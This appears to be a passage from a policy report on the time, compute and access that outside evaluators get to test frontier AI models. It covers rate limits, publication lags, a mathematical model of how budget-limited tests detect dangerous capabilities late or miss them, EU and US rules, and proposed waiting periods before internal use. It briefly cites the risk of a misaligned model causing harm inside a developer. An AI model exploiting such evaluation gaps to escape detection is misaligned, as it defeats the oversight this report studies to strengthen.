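Outside testers usually need the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all felt "downstream of this problem". A tester can ask for three weeks but has little leverage if the developer offers only one. The developer also chooses when the window opens. AISI received access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice".

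Testers often have to share one rate-limited connection, which can make a short access window effectively shorter. In the running example, 1,200 rollouts of 10 million tokens each take 20 hours at 10 million tokens a minute. If four testers run tests of this size at once and share the limit equally, each needs 80 hours, or more than three days. At 1 million tokens a minute, each would need 33 days.

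The testers could do better by taking turns. The first would then finish after 20 hours, the second after 40, the third after 60 and the last after 80, so three would finish sooner than before and the last no later. But they would have to coordinate, and each would need its harness ready when its turn came. A separate limit for each tester would be simpler, although the developer would have to set aside more computing capacity.

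Checkpoints also change during testing. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days, and Apollo received its second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. After each change, testers must decide whether to repeat their work or assume that the old results still hold. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 appeared to fit the final model, a check that requires some access to that model.

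Charnock and colleagues explain why developers may prefer short access windows. A short window makes it easier to meet a release date, requires less staff time to support and oversee outside testers, and leaves less time for the model to change before release. Developers also worry about leaks, especially when testers can see confidential information or examine a model's internals.

Other industries have ways to reduce some of the work of preparing for an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that each evaluation needs less negotiation, and appointing one person to coordinate with the testers. These measures could shorten the preparation, but a developer that had already fixed its release date might still give testers only a week of access.

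### The order in which governments test

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before other countries' agencies received the models.

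Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the UK government's testing body, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. METR, a US nonprofit, therefore had ten business days with a model that AISI couldn't use.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had already reversed the request. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range, shortly before OpenAI released the model.

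The US government had some reason to want the first look, since CAISI's week with Opus 4.6 had uncovered unknown vulnerabilities. But if the agencies test one after the other, they have to divide the time before release. AISI had eight days to test Opus 4.5, starting on November 13, 2025, 11 days before release. If CAISI had taken the first week, AISI would have had four days at most. To give AISI its eight days, Anthropic would have had to provide the model earlier or delay the release.

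### Release pace and testing capacity

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. A team that needed two weeks per model would have had time for 3.5 evaluations in that period. If three developers released models at the same pace, they would produce 12 models to test, enough work for three to four teams.

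Hiring more teams would let evaluators cover more models, but each evaluation would still take two weeks. To get results before a model's release, evaluators would need access at least two weeks ahead, often while they were still testing the previous model.

METR published its summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its summary on Opus 5.5 on September 22. Its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 are dated September 23. METR was also carrying out a wider risk assessment from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

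METR could work at this pace partly because it did not run every test itself. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Its conclusions therefore depend on Anthropic's accuracy and openness. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

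Running a small set of hard tasks is another way to save time, but it may not give an answer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to set that limit, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks. METR also considered past trends and some information from Anthropic, and still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

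### Lighter testing for minor updates

Four releases may not need four full evaluations if some are small updates. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access, with little information about how the developer built the model, might suit a minor update. They would reserve deeper access for models with large jumps in ability.

METR took a similar approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models sustaining themselves without human help, so it mainly had to check whether the new model was an incremental development. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and asked OpenAI to confirm that nothing important had changed in how it trained the model. METR had preliminary findings ten days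 after receiving the first checkpoint, compared with 22 days for GPT-5.

This saved time, but METR did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances. It also did not manage a fully fair comparison with other scaffolds during the assessment. If one of those scaffolds had worked much better, the model's time horizon would have been higher than METR's estimate.

Lighter testing also requires someone to decide that an update is minor before testing it thoroughly. The version number is a poor guide. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it was not a minor upgrade and should have been numbered at least 4.7. But no participant in Anthropic's survey rated the improvement over Opus 4.5 as larger than the previous jump, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

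Past trends can help, but they may go out of date quickly. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated that the time horizon of OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in a worst case. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out that February, and METR's estimate of its time horizon, as corrected in March, was about 12 hours. Anthropic's model had come close to the worst case for OpenAI's models two months early, although the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain and the two figures concern different task sets.

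A developer could start with a short test and agree to delay the release if the result was well above the trend. Without that agreement, the testers might discover only a few days before launch that they needed two more weeks.

### How long independent results take to appear

METR's time-horizon log gives the date each result was added. Comparing those dates with release dates gives a publication lag for each model.

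| Model | Released | Added to the log | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | April 4, 2025 | 39 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 1 day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | none |
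| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 days |

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, and METR could publish its results at launch. METR also had access to Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR among the outside evaluators, and METR's summary appeared on release day.

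METR published its result for Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after the model's release, far longer than the one or two weeks it gives as its typical minimum. METR probably spent much of that time waiting for staff or for its enlarged task set, which it introduced in January. The lag for Opus 4.5 was shorter, but Anthropic replaced that model with Opus 4.6 after 73 days, so Opus 4.5 had no entry in METR's log for about a third of its time as the newest Opus model.

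The log probably understates how long the public waits, because it includes lags only for models that METR measured. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no result when METR made its last entry in May 2026, so an average of the lags would leave them out. The earlier dates may also be imprecise, because METR launched the page only in February 2026 and might have announced some results elsewhere first.

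Full reports can take longer than a single estimate. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and METR's list of evaluations dates its report on the model to August 7, 86 days later.

Evidence can also be old by the time it is published. METR (2026) dated its observations about an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 but published them on November 9, 47 days later. By then, METR had finished a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its fuller view.

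## A mathematical model of late detection

A simulation can show how late a test detects danger, because the researcher chooses the day on which the AI model crosses the danger threshold. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated an evaluator who tests steadily improving models but can't afford the hardest tasks. The delay comes from this shortage of money. The simulation leaves out turnaround time, so the evaluator gets each result immediately.

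### How ability and cost grow

The model counts difficulty in doublings. A task that takes a person 2^x seconds has difficulty x, so a one-hour task has a difficulty of about 11.8 and a two-hour task 12.8. An AI model's success rate follows the logistic curve that METR uses to estimate time horizons:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(s(x − h)))

Here h is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Bova used METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubles about every seven months, and h rises by one with each doubling. The slopes in METR's data varied considerably between models, and Bova used their average throughout. The simulation tests a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030.

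Bova then compared the cost of METR's runs with the human time for each task, allowing for the lower cost of failed attempts. Doubling the human time typically doubled the cost, which gives

c(x) = 2^(x/d)

where c(x) is the cost of a task of difficulty x, and d is the increase in difficulty that doubles the cost, about 1. AISI's power law for tokens implies a similar or slightly slower rise.

The danger threshold is a time horizon of 2^20 seconds (h = 20), or 291 hours. Bova calls this roughly two weeks, which is correct in clock time, but METR measures human time in hours of work. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), counts a month of work as 167 hours, so the threshold is closer to seven working weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. If horizons double every seven months from there, they reach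 the threshold in late 2029.

### What a small budget leaves out

A full evaluation covers tasks from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. The easiest has difficulty b and the hardest has difficulty u:

b = h − δ/s

u = h + δ/s

For the logistic curve, δ is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If the evaluator picks r tasks for each unit of difficulty, the full cost C is

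C = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d))

When the budget R is smaller than C, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. The easy end stays at b, and the new hard end is

u_new = d × log₂(R × ln 2 / (r × d) + 2^(b/d))

Suppose a model has just reached the threshold of 20, the full window runs from 18 to 22, and d is 1. Tasks between 21 and 22 make up a quarter of the test but use 53% of the full budget. With half the budget, the top of the window falls to about 21.1. With a tenth, it falls to about 19.3, so the test has no task as long as the threshold. Extending the window to 20 takes a fifth of the full budget.

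The formula also works for an evaluator short of time if R is the number of tokens a rate limit allows and token use also doubles when human time doubles. An evaluator who lost access after using a third of the token allowance would get up to about 20.6.

This window is narrow to keep the arithmetic simple. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a much flatter curve. With that curve, the full window would span more than ten doublings, and a tenth of the budget would still cover tasks four times as long as the horizon. The full test would need tasks of about 480 hours, but METR has none longer than 30.

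### Why weighted scores detect late

Bova compared two ways of deciding that a model has crossed the threshold. In METR's method, the evaluator fits the logistic curve and raises the alarm when the estimate of h reaches 20. In the alternative, which Bova calls business as usual, the evaluator multiplies the success rate at each level of difficulty by that difficulty and adds up the results, so harder tasks count for more. Bova set the alarm for this weighted score at 62.5, roughly what a model at the threshold would get on a full test.

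The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late and became increasingly likely to miss it for the whole simulated period. The fitted curve did not lag, even under large budget cuts.

The weighted score lags because missing tasks add nothing to it while the alarm level stays the same. Suppose a small test has one level at each difficulty from 18 to 22, and a model at the threshold succeeds 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the time. Its weighted score is 47.9, which becomes the alarm level. With half the budget, the evaluator has no result for the hardest level, and the score falls to 45.7. The alarm then goes off only once models have improved enough to make up the difference.

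The table extends this invented example. It assumes that the evaluator moves the window up as models improve and always has the same share of the full budget.

| Share of full budget | Hardest affordable difficulty | Score at the threshold | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 47.9 | none |
| 50% | 21.1 | 45.7 | about 6 months |
| 25% | 20.2 | 40.5 | about 2 years |
| 10% | 19.3 | 30.5 | about 6 years |

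A plain average of the model's success rate would err in the opposite direction, rising from 50% on the full test to 83% on the cheapest, because only the easier tasks would be left.

An evaluator with a tenth of the budget could lower the alarm level to 30.5, but would first have to know how well a model at the threshold does on the remaining tasks. It could also keep every difficulty level and run fewer tasks at each. The score would then be noisier, but it wouldn't be too low on average. Bova's result therefore depends partly on the assumption that evaluators cut the hardest tasks first.

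The fitted curve avoids the lag by extrapolating. In the example, the odds of success are 9 to 1 at difficulty 18 and 3 to 1 at 19. The odds fall to a third with each doubling, so the curve predicts even odds at 20. The evaluator can identify the crossing without running any task at the threshold.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

Bova's simulated models follow the same kind of logistic curve that the estimator fits, so the simulation can't test whether real models do. It shows only that the method still works with missing tasks if its main assumption, that models follow such a curve, is true.

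Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If the evaluator with a tenth of the budget measured 80% success at difficulty 19 instead of 75%, the estimated horizon would rise from 291 hours to 476. At 70%, it would fall to 225. Using one slope for all models reduces this sensitivity, and METR found that a logistic curve with a shared slope gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. That supports Bova's use of an average slope.

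Fitting other reasonable curves lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 35%. If the lower figures are right, and horizons double every seven months, METR's usual method would trigger a warning more than four months early. Part of the difference comes from very short tasks, because a few unexpected failures on them flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had improved its results.

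Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the curve's shape more directly. They analysed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The assumption held fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this flat stretch improved predictions on held-out tasks, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

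Their results give some support to the logistic curve for today's strongest models, where the different fits nearly agree. But Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern, and Bova's threshold is almost ten times as long as METR's longest tasks.

The lag would return if tasks near the threshold stopped getting harder for AI. Suppose tasks of difficulty 19, 20 and 21 were all equally hard for AI. A model that succeeded half the time at 19 would also do so at 20, so it would already have reached the threshold. An evaluator who tested only up to 19 would estimate h as 19 and wait for another doubling, which takes seven months on Bova's trend. If tasks instead got harder for AI more quickly beyond 19, the evaluator would raise a false alarm.

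An evaluator may also learn less from repeated attempts than the simulation suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures. The share would be about 60% if the outcomes were independent and followed the logistic curve.

These problems matter most when the estimate falls below the threshold and the evaluator wants to conclude that a model is safe. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators often demonstrate what a model can do but rarely provide rigorous statistical evidence of what it can't. With a tenth of the budget in the example, the evaluator would have made no attempts at difficulty 20, and the conclusion would depend entirely on the curve.

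### Crossings that tests never catch

A test suite can also have gaps, so that a model gains an ability and no test picks it up. Bova and two colleagues studied this in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. Their model places danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives the tests a sensitivity k at each level. If k is constant, the chance that the tests have still missed a crossing is

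chance of missing = e^(−k(y − y*))

where y* is the threshold and y is the danger level that the model has reached. The chance shrinks as the model moves further past the threshold and more tests have an opportunity to catch it.

In the paper's example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. The more sensitive of the two test suites detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weaker one after 1.5. The weaker suite has a just under 10% chance of never detecting it. Sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.

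The team then reduced both suites' sensitivity above level 6 to 0.1, as might happen if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests. The weaker suite's chance of missing the crossing rose to 40%, but its average lag fell to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only the crossings it caught. When the team moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, both suites missed more than 80% of crossings.

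The paper recommends dividing money between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. An evaluator who builds only tests near the frontier may be unprepared for a sudden advance, and one who tests only at the threshold gets little warning as models approach it. An evaluator who starts late must also spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detection.

The model uses invented numbers and assumes there are no false alarms. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to work out the sensitivity of real evaluations from published results, so their model can compare testing strategies but can't yet estimate the detection lag for an actual suite.

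### How much growth a delay hides

Neither model includes the days that evaluators spend on access, repairs and review. If a result is D days old when it arrives and the time horizon doubles every T days, the growth since the test is

hidden growth = 2^(D/T) − 1

In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. At that rate, about 8% growth goes undetected during a two-week delay and about 61% during a 90-day delay.

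The doubling time may now be shorter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate doesn't measure time horizons directly, so the last row of the table is only a rough illustration.

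| Doubling time | Basis | Hidden by 14 days | Hidden by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 5% | 37% |
| 131 days | models since 2023 | 8% | 61% |
| 89 days | models since 2024 | 12% | 102% |
| 44 days | twice the rate since 2024 | 25% | about 310% |

A two-week delay matters little to someone following the long-term trend. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is much more than 8%. Even 61% is within that range, although a delay always makes the latest result too low, while random errors partly cancel out over many models. Bova's simulation can't represent a two-week delay because it advances in three-month steps.

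Two weeks can be the whole access window for a decision about one release. The percentages also assume smooth growth, but ability can jump when a new model appears. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, compared Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, from April. Using scores read off a graph of a broad capability index, it found that two months had brought a gain that previously took about six. A second calculation put the gain at 8.6 months of progress.

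If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it would grow by a factor of 2.6 to 4 in six to 8.6 months. Anyone relying on the previous model's result during a two-week evaluation of the new model would therefore be wrong by far more than 8%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a possible real case of late detection. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this view on November 5, 113 days later. If the models had crossed the threshold, a larger testing budget might not have led to earlier detection, because METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

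## How much time laws, codes and proposed waiting periods allow

A voluntary EU code gives about four weeks as an example of an adequate period for testing a frontier model, and a voluntary US scheme sets about four weeks as the maximum. Neither guarantees evaluators that time. US state laws set deadlines for publishing documents and reporting incidents, but no minimum time for testing. Several recent proposals would instead make developers wait before they use a new model themselves.

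### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and manage the large-scale risks these create, which the Act calls systemic risks. It doesn't specify how long testing should take. That detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

Companies that sign the Code commit to giving both their own evaluators and independent ones enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

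The 20 days are only an example, so a company could allow less time and argue that this was adequate for a particular risk. It is also unclear when the period starts. Evaluators can do much of the design work before they have the model, so a company might count days when nobody could query the model.

The commitments on computing could matter as much as the one on time. Signatories must provide enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and the Code lists rate limits among the things they can adjust to get the best performance from a model. In the running example, with 50 million tokens per rollout, the rate limit determines whether the run takes up to 4.2 days or up to 42. A period of 20 business days would leave more than three weeks for set-up, repairs and review with the shorter run, but would be too short for the longer one.

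AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure but applies it more narrowly. According to the passage miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". An evaluator could cite AEF-1 to argue for four weeks to test a new kind of model, but it would give less support for taking that long to test a routine update.

### Exceptions and enforcement in the EU

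A signatory can skip independent evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The signatory must also have no reason to expect that the new model could cause serious harm in new ways.

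A quick benchmark may not be precise enough for this comparison. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error can be about 10 points, so equal scores could hide a real improvement. The Code requires companies to leave a safety margin wide enough for such errors, but doesn't specify how wide.

If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. That is more than twice the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

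Companies can also go without independent evaluators if they search early and find nobody qualified. The Code suggests keeping a public call open for 20 business days, so searching first and testing afterwards would take about eight weeks. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Only signatories have made these commitments. Other companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. However, developers don't have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

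Arranging access for the Commission's own tests could cause another delay. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission's more detailed draft rules would let it examine a model's weights and the computers that host it, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, commented on the draft in April and welcomed the detail, partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over access, which could easily take longer than the tests.

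### The US executive order

The US scheme covers a narrower set of dangers. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, concerns models with advanced cyber abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies first build a classified set of benchmarks. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

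Thirty days is slightly longer than 20 business days (28 calendar days). But the 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government only a week and stay within the limit. Following the order is also voluntary.

The 30 days may not include the time needed to decide whether a model is covered, since agencies have to test it on the benchmarks first. Outsiders can't estimate how long this testing takes without knowing the number of tasks or the token budget. They also can't check whether a low token budget has kept a dangerous model below the threshold.

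The Federation of American Scientists raises the related concern that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models independently. It acknowledges that this would take more time, but considers the delay manageable because these centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

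An earlier government proposal, from May, would have allowed 90 days. Industry had suggested 14, according to a single-source report by Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website. The site described the 90 days as a national security measure to give agencies time for more than cursory checks. The final period of 30 days is much closer to industry's reported suggestion. That would be long enough for a typical METR evaluation, but perhaps not for one that needed new tasks or uncovered an unexpected problem.

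The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. Without the text, an outside evaluator couldn't tell how agencies would divide the available time or whether they would share their results.

### Deadlines in state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They therefore have to run any tests they promise in it, but they don't have to promise evaluators a particular number of days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

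New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit can check whether a company follows its procedures, but it is too infrequent to inform most release decisions. A company that released a model every 73 days would release five between audits.

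The shortest deadlines in these laws, and in the EU Code, are for reporting incidents after they happen.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | a person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
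| RAISE Act | critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | critical safety incident | 15 days |

SB 53 shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines in the EU Code start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes two months to discover this can still report on time.

Even a narrow test might not finish before the first report is due, because a low rate limit can stretch a one-day run to more than a week. The Code allows for this by letting the root cause analysis follow later, though the first report must cover what happened and how the company responded. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

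Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

### Models in use before release

Most of the testing periods above come before a release, but developers often start using a model much earlier. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

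METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release misses some of the risk, because before then employees could misuse a model, a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company, or someone could steal its weights. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Between two of these summaries, a developer could train a model and use it to help build the next one.

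Delaying only the public release could widen the gap between the models a company uses and the models outsiders can examine. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. If development continued, an evaluator given four weeks with a model might finish testing it just as the developer finished a stronger one.

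### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation that would apply before internal use as well as before release. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

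Amodei also proposed a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). During that time, a developer with a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

The main purpose of the wait is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei doesn't think AI can yet build its successors without human help, but believes it may be able to soon. The wait would also give evaluators time to test each model before the developer used it to help build the next one.

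Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. Its commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". For the first 14 days after training, the company will not use the model for research that improves AI capabilities. Under this wording, Anthropic can still use the model for other work, such as safety research, and can decide which models count.

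*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. The company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

### A minimum wait before any internal use

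*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Developers would have to wait a minimum number of days before using a model internally for anything except safety testing. The minimum would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90.

Under this plan, a developer saves checkpoints throughout training and registers a hash of each one with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, and even a small change to the weights produces a different hash. The auditor can confirm that the checkpoint in use is the one the developer registered, without receiving the weights. The waiting period starts when the developer registers the hash.

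The developer can keep training a checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Methods would also keep improving during the delay, which could cause a larger jump when training resumed.

A company that registered a checkpoint every day would have a newly eligible one each day after the first ten days. Its staff would always work with a model at least ten days old, but they wouldn't have to stop work. Testing every checkpoint thoroughly would be harder to keep up, because if each evaluation took ten days, the company would need to run ten at once.

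Having to refile for each new version can also delay safety fixes. If evaluators find a problem on day nine and the developer retrains the model to correct it, the new weights have a new hash and the wait starts again. annawang mentions starting the period from a sufficiently similar earlier checkpoint instead. This would save time, but someone would have to decide what counts as sufficiently similar.

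The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. This comparison would prevent a developer from avoiding the rule through many small improvements. For example, if each of ten checkpoints were 5% better than the one before, the last would be 63% better than the starting point. Models below a fixed level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

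In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named checkpoint for one incident. For example, a developer might have a corrected model that could stop another model already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or revoke the approval.

### Comparing the periods with turnaround times

The table compares these periods with METR's usual minimum of one to two weeks, the two to four weeks that AISI's first two tiers took together, and the running example's maximum of 42 days at the low rate limit.

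| Period | Calendar days | METR evaluation | AISI's first two tiers | Running example at the low rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| annawang's initial wait | 10 | only a quick one | no | no |
| Anthropic's wait | 14 | often | only at the fastest | no |
| EU Code's example | 28 | usually | yes | no |
| Executive Order 14409 | up to 30 | usually, if agencies get the full period | yes, on the same condition | no |
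| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 | yes | yes | yes |

These comparisons assume that evaluators get access on the first day and already have suitable tasks, but neither is certain. Even a 90-day wait would be too short to build a test like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months. Evaluators also need part of the waiting period to discuss their findings with the developer, who may have to change the model's safeguards.

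The 20-business-day standard would double the time METR had with each of two Anthropic models in September 2026, which was ten business days. A 14-day wait could provide the same ten business days, but only if the developer gave METR access as soon as training ended.

### How much a wait slows development

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and building its successor would take 120 days at the old speed. With no wait, the developer uses the new model immediately and finishes in 60 days. With a 60-day wait, it does half the work at the old speed during the wait and the other half in 30 days afterwards, for a total of 90 days. The wait therefore adds 30 days.

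More generally, if the new model speeds up research by a factor of s, a wait of w days adds

added time = w × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the developer doesn't finish the next model before the wait ends. Over four generations with a speed-up of two each time, a 60-day wait would add 120 days and a 14-day wait would add 28. If a model made research only 10% faster than its predecessor did, a 60-day wait would add less than six days.

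This simple calculation leaves out limits on computing and assumes that each generation brings the same speed-up. Two published estimates instead use a detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland estimated how long the waits would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

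| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the same group's model, so one can't be used to confirm the other. Lifland calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain, and they depend on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A rule that covered only major releases would probably have less effect.

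Amodei had argued that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would be much shorter than that. Häggström criticizes Anthropic's 14-day wait more harshly. Even if recursive self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels, as Häggström supposes, six such waits would add at most 84 days.

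A waiting period could be long enough to test a model even if it is too short to slow the field much. If evaluators who need two weeks now have no guaranteed time, a guaranteed 14 days could let them get a result they would otherwise miss. The estimates of delay matter more to people who want additional years to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

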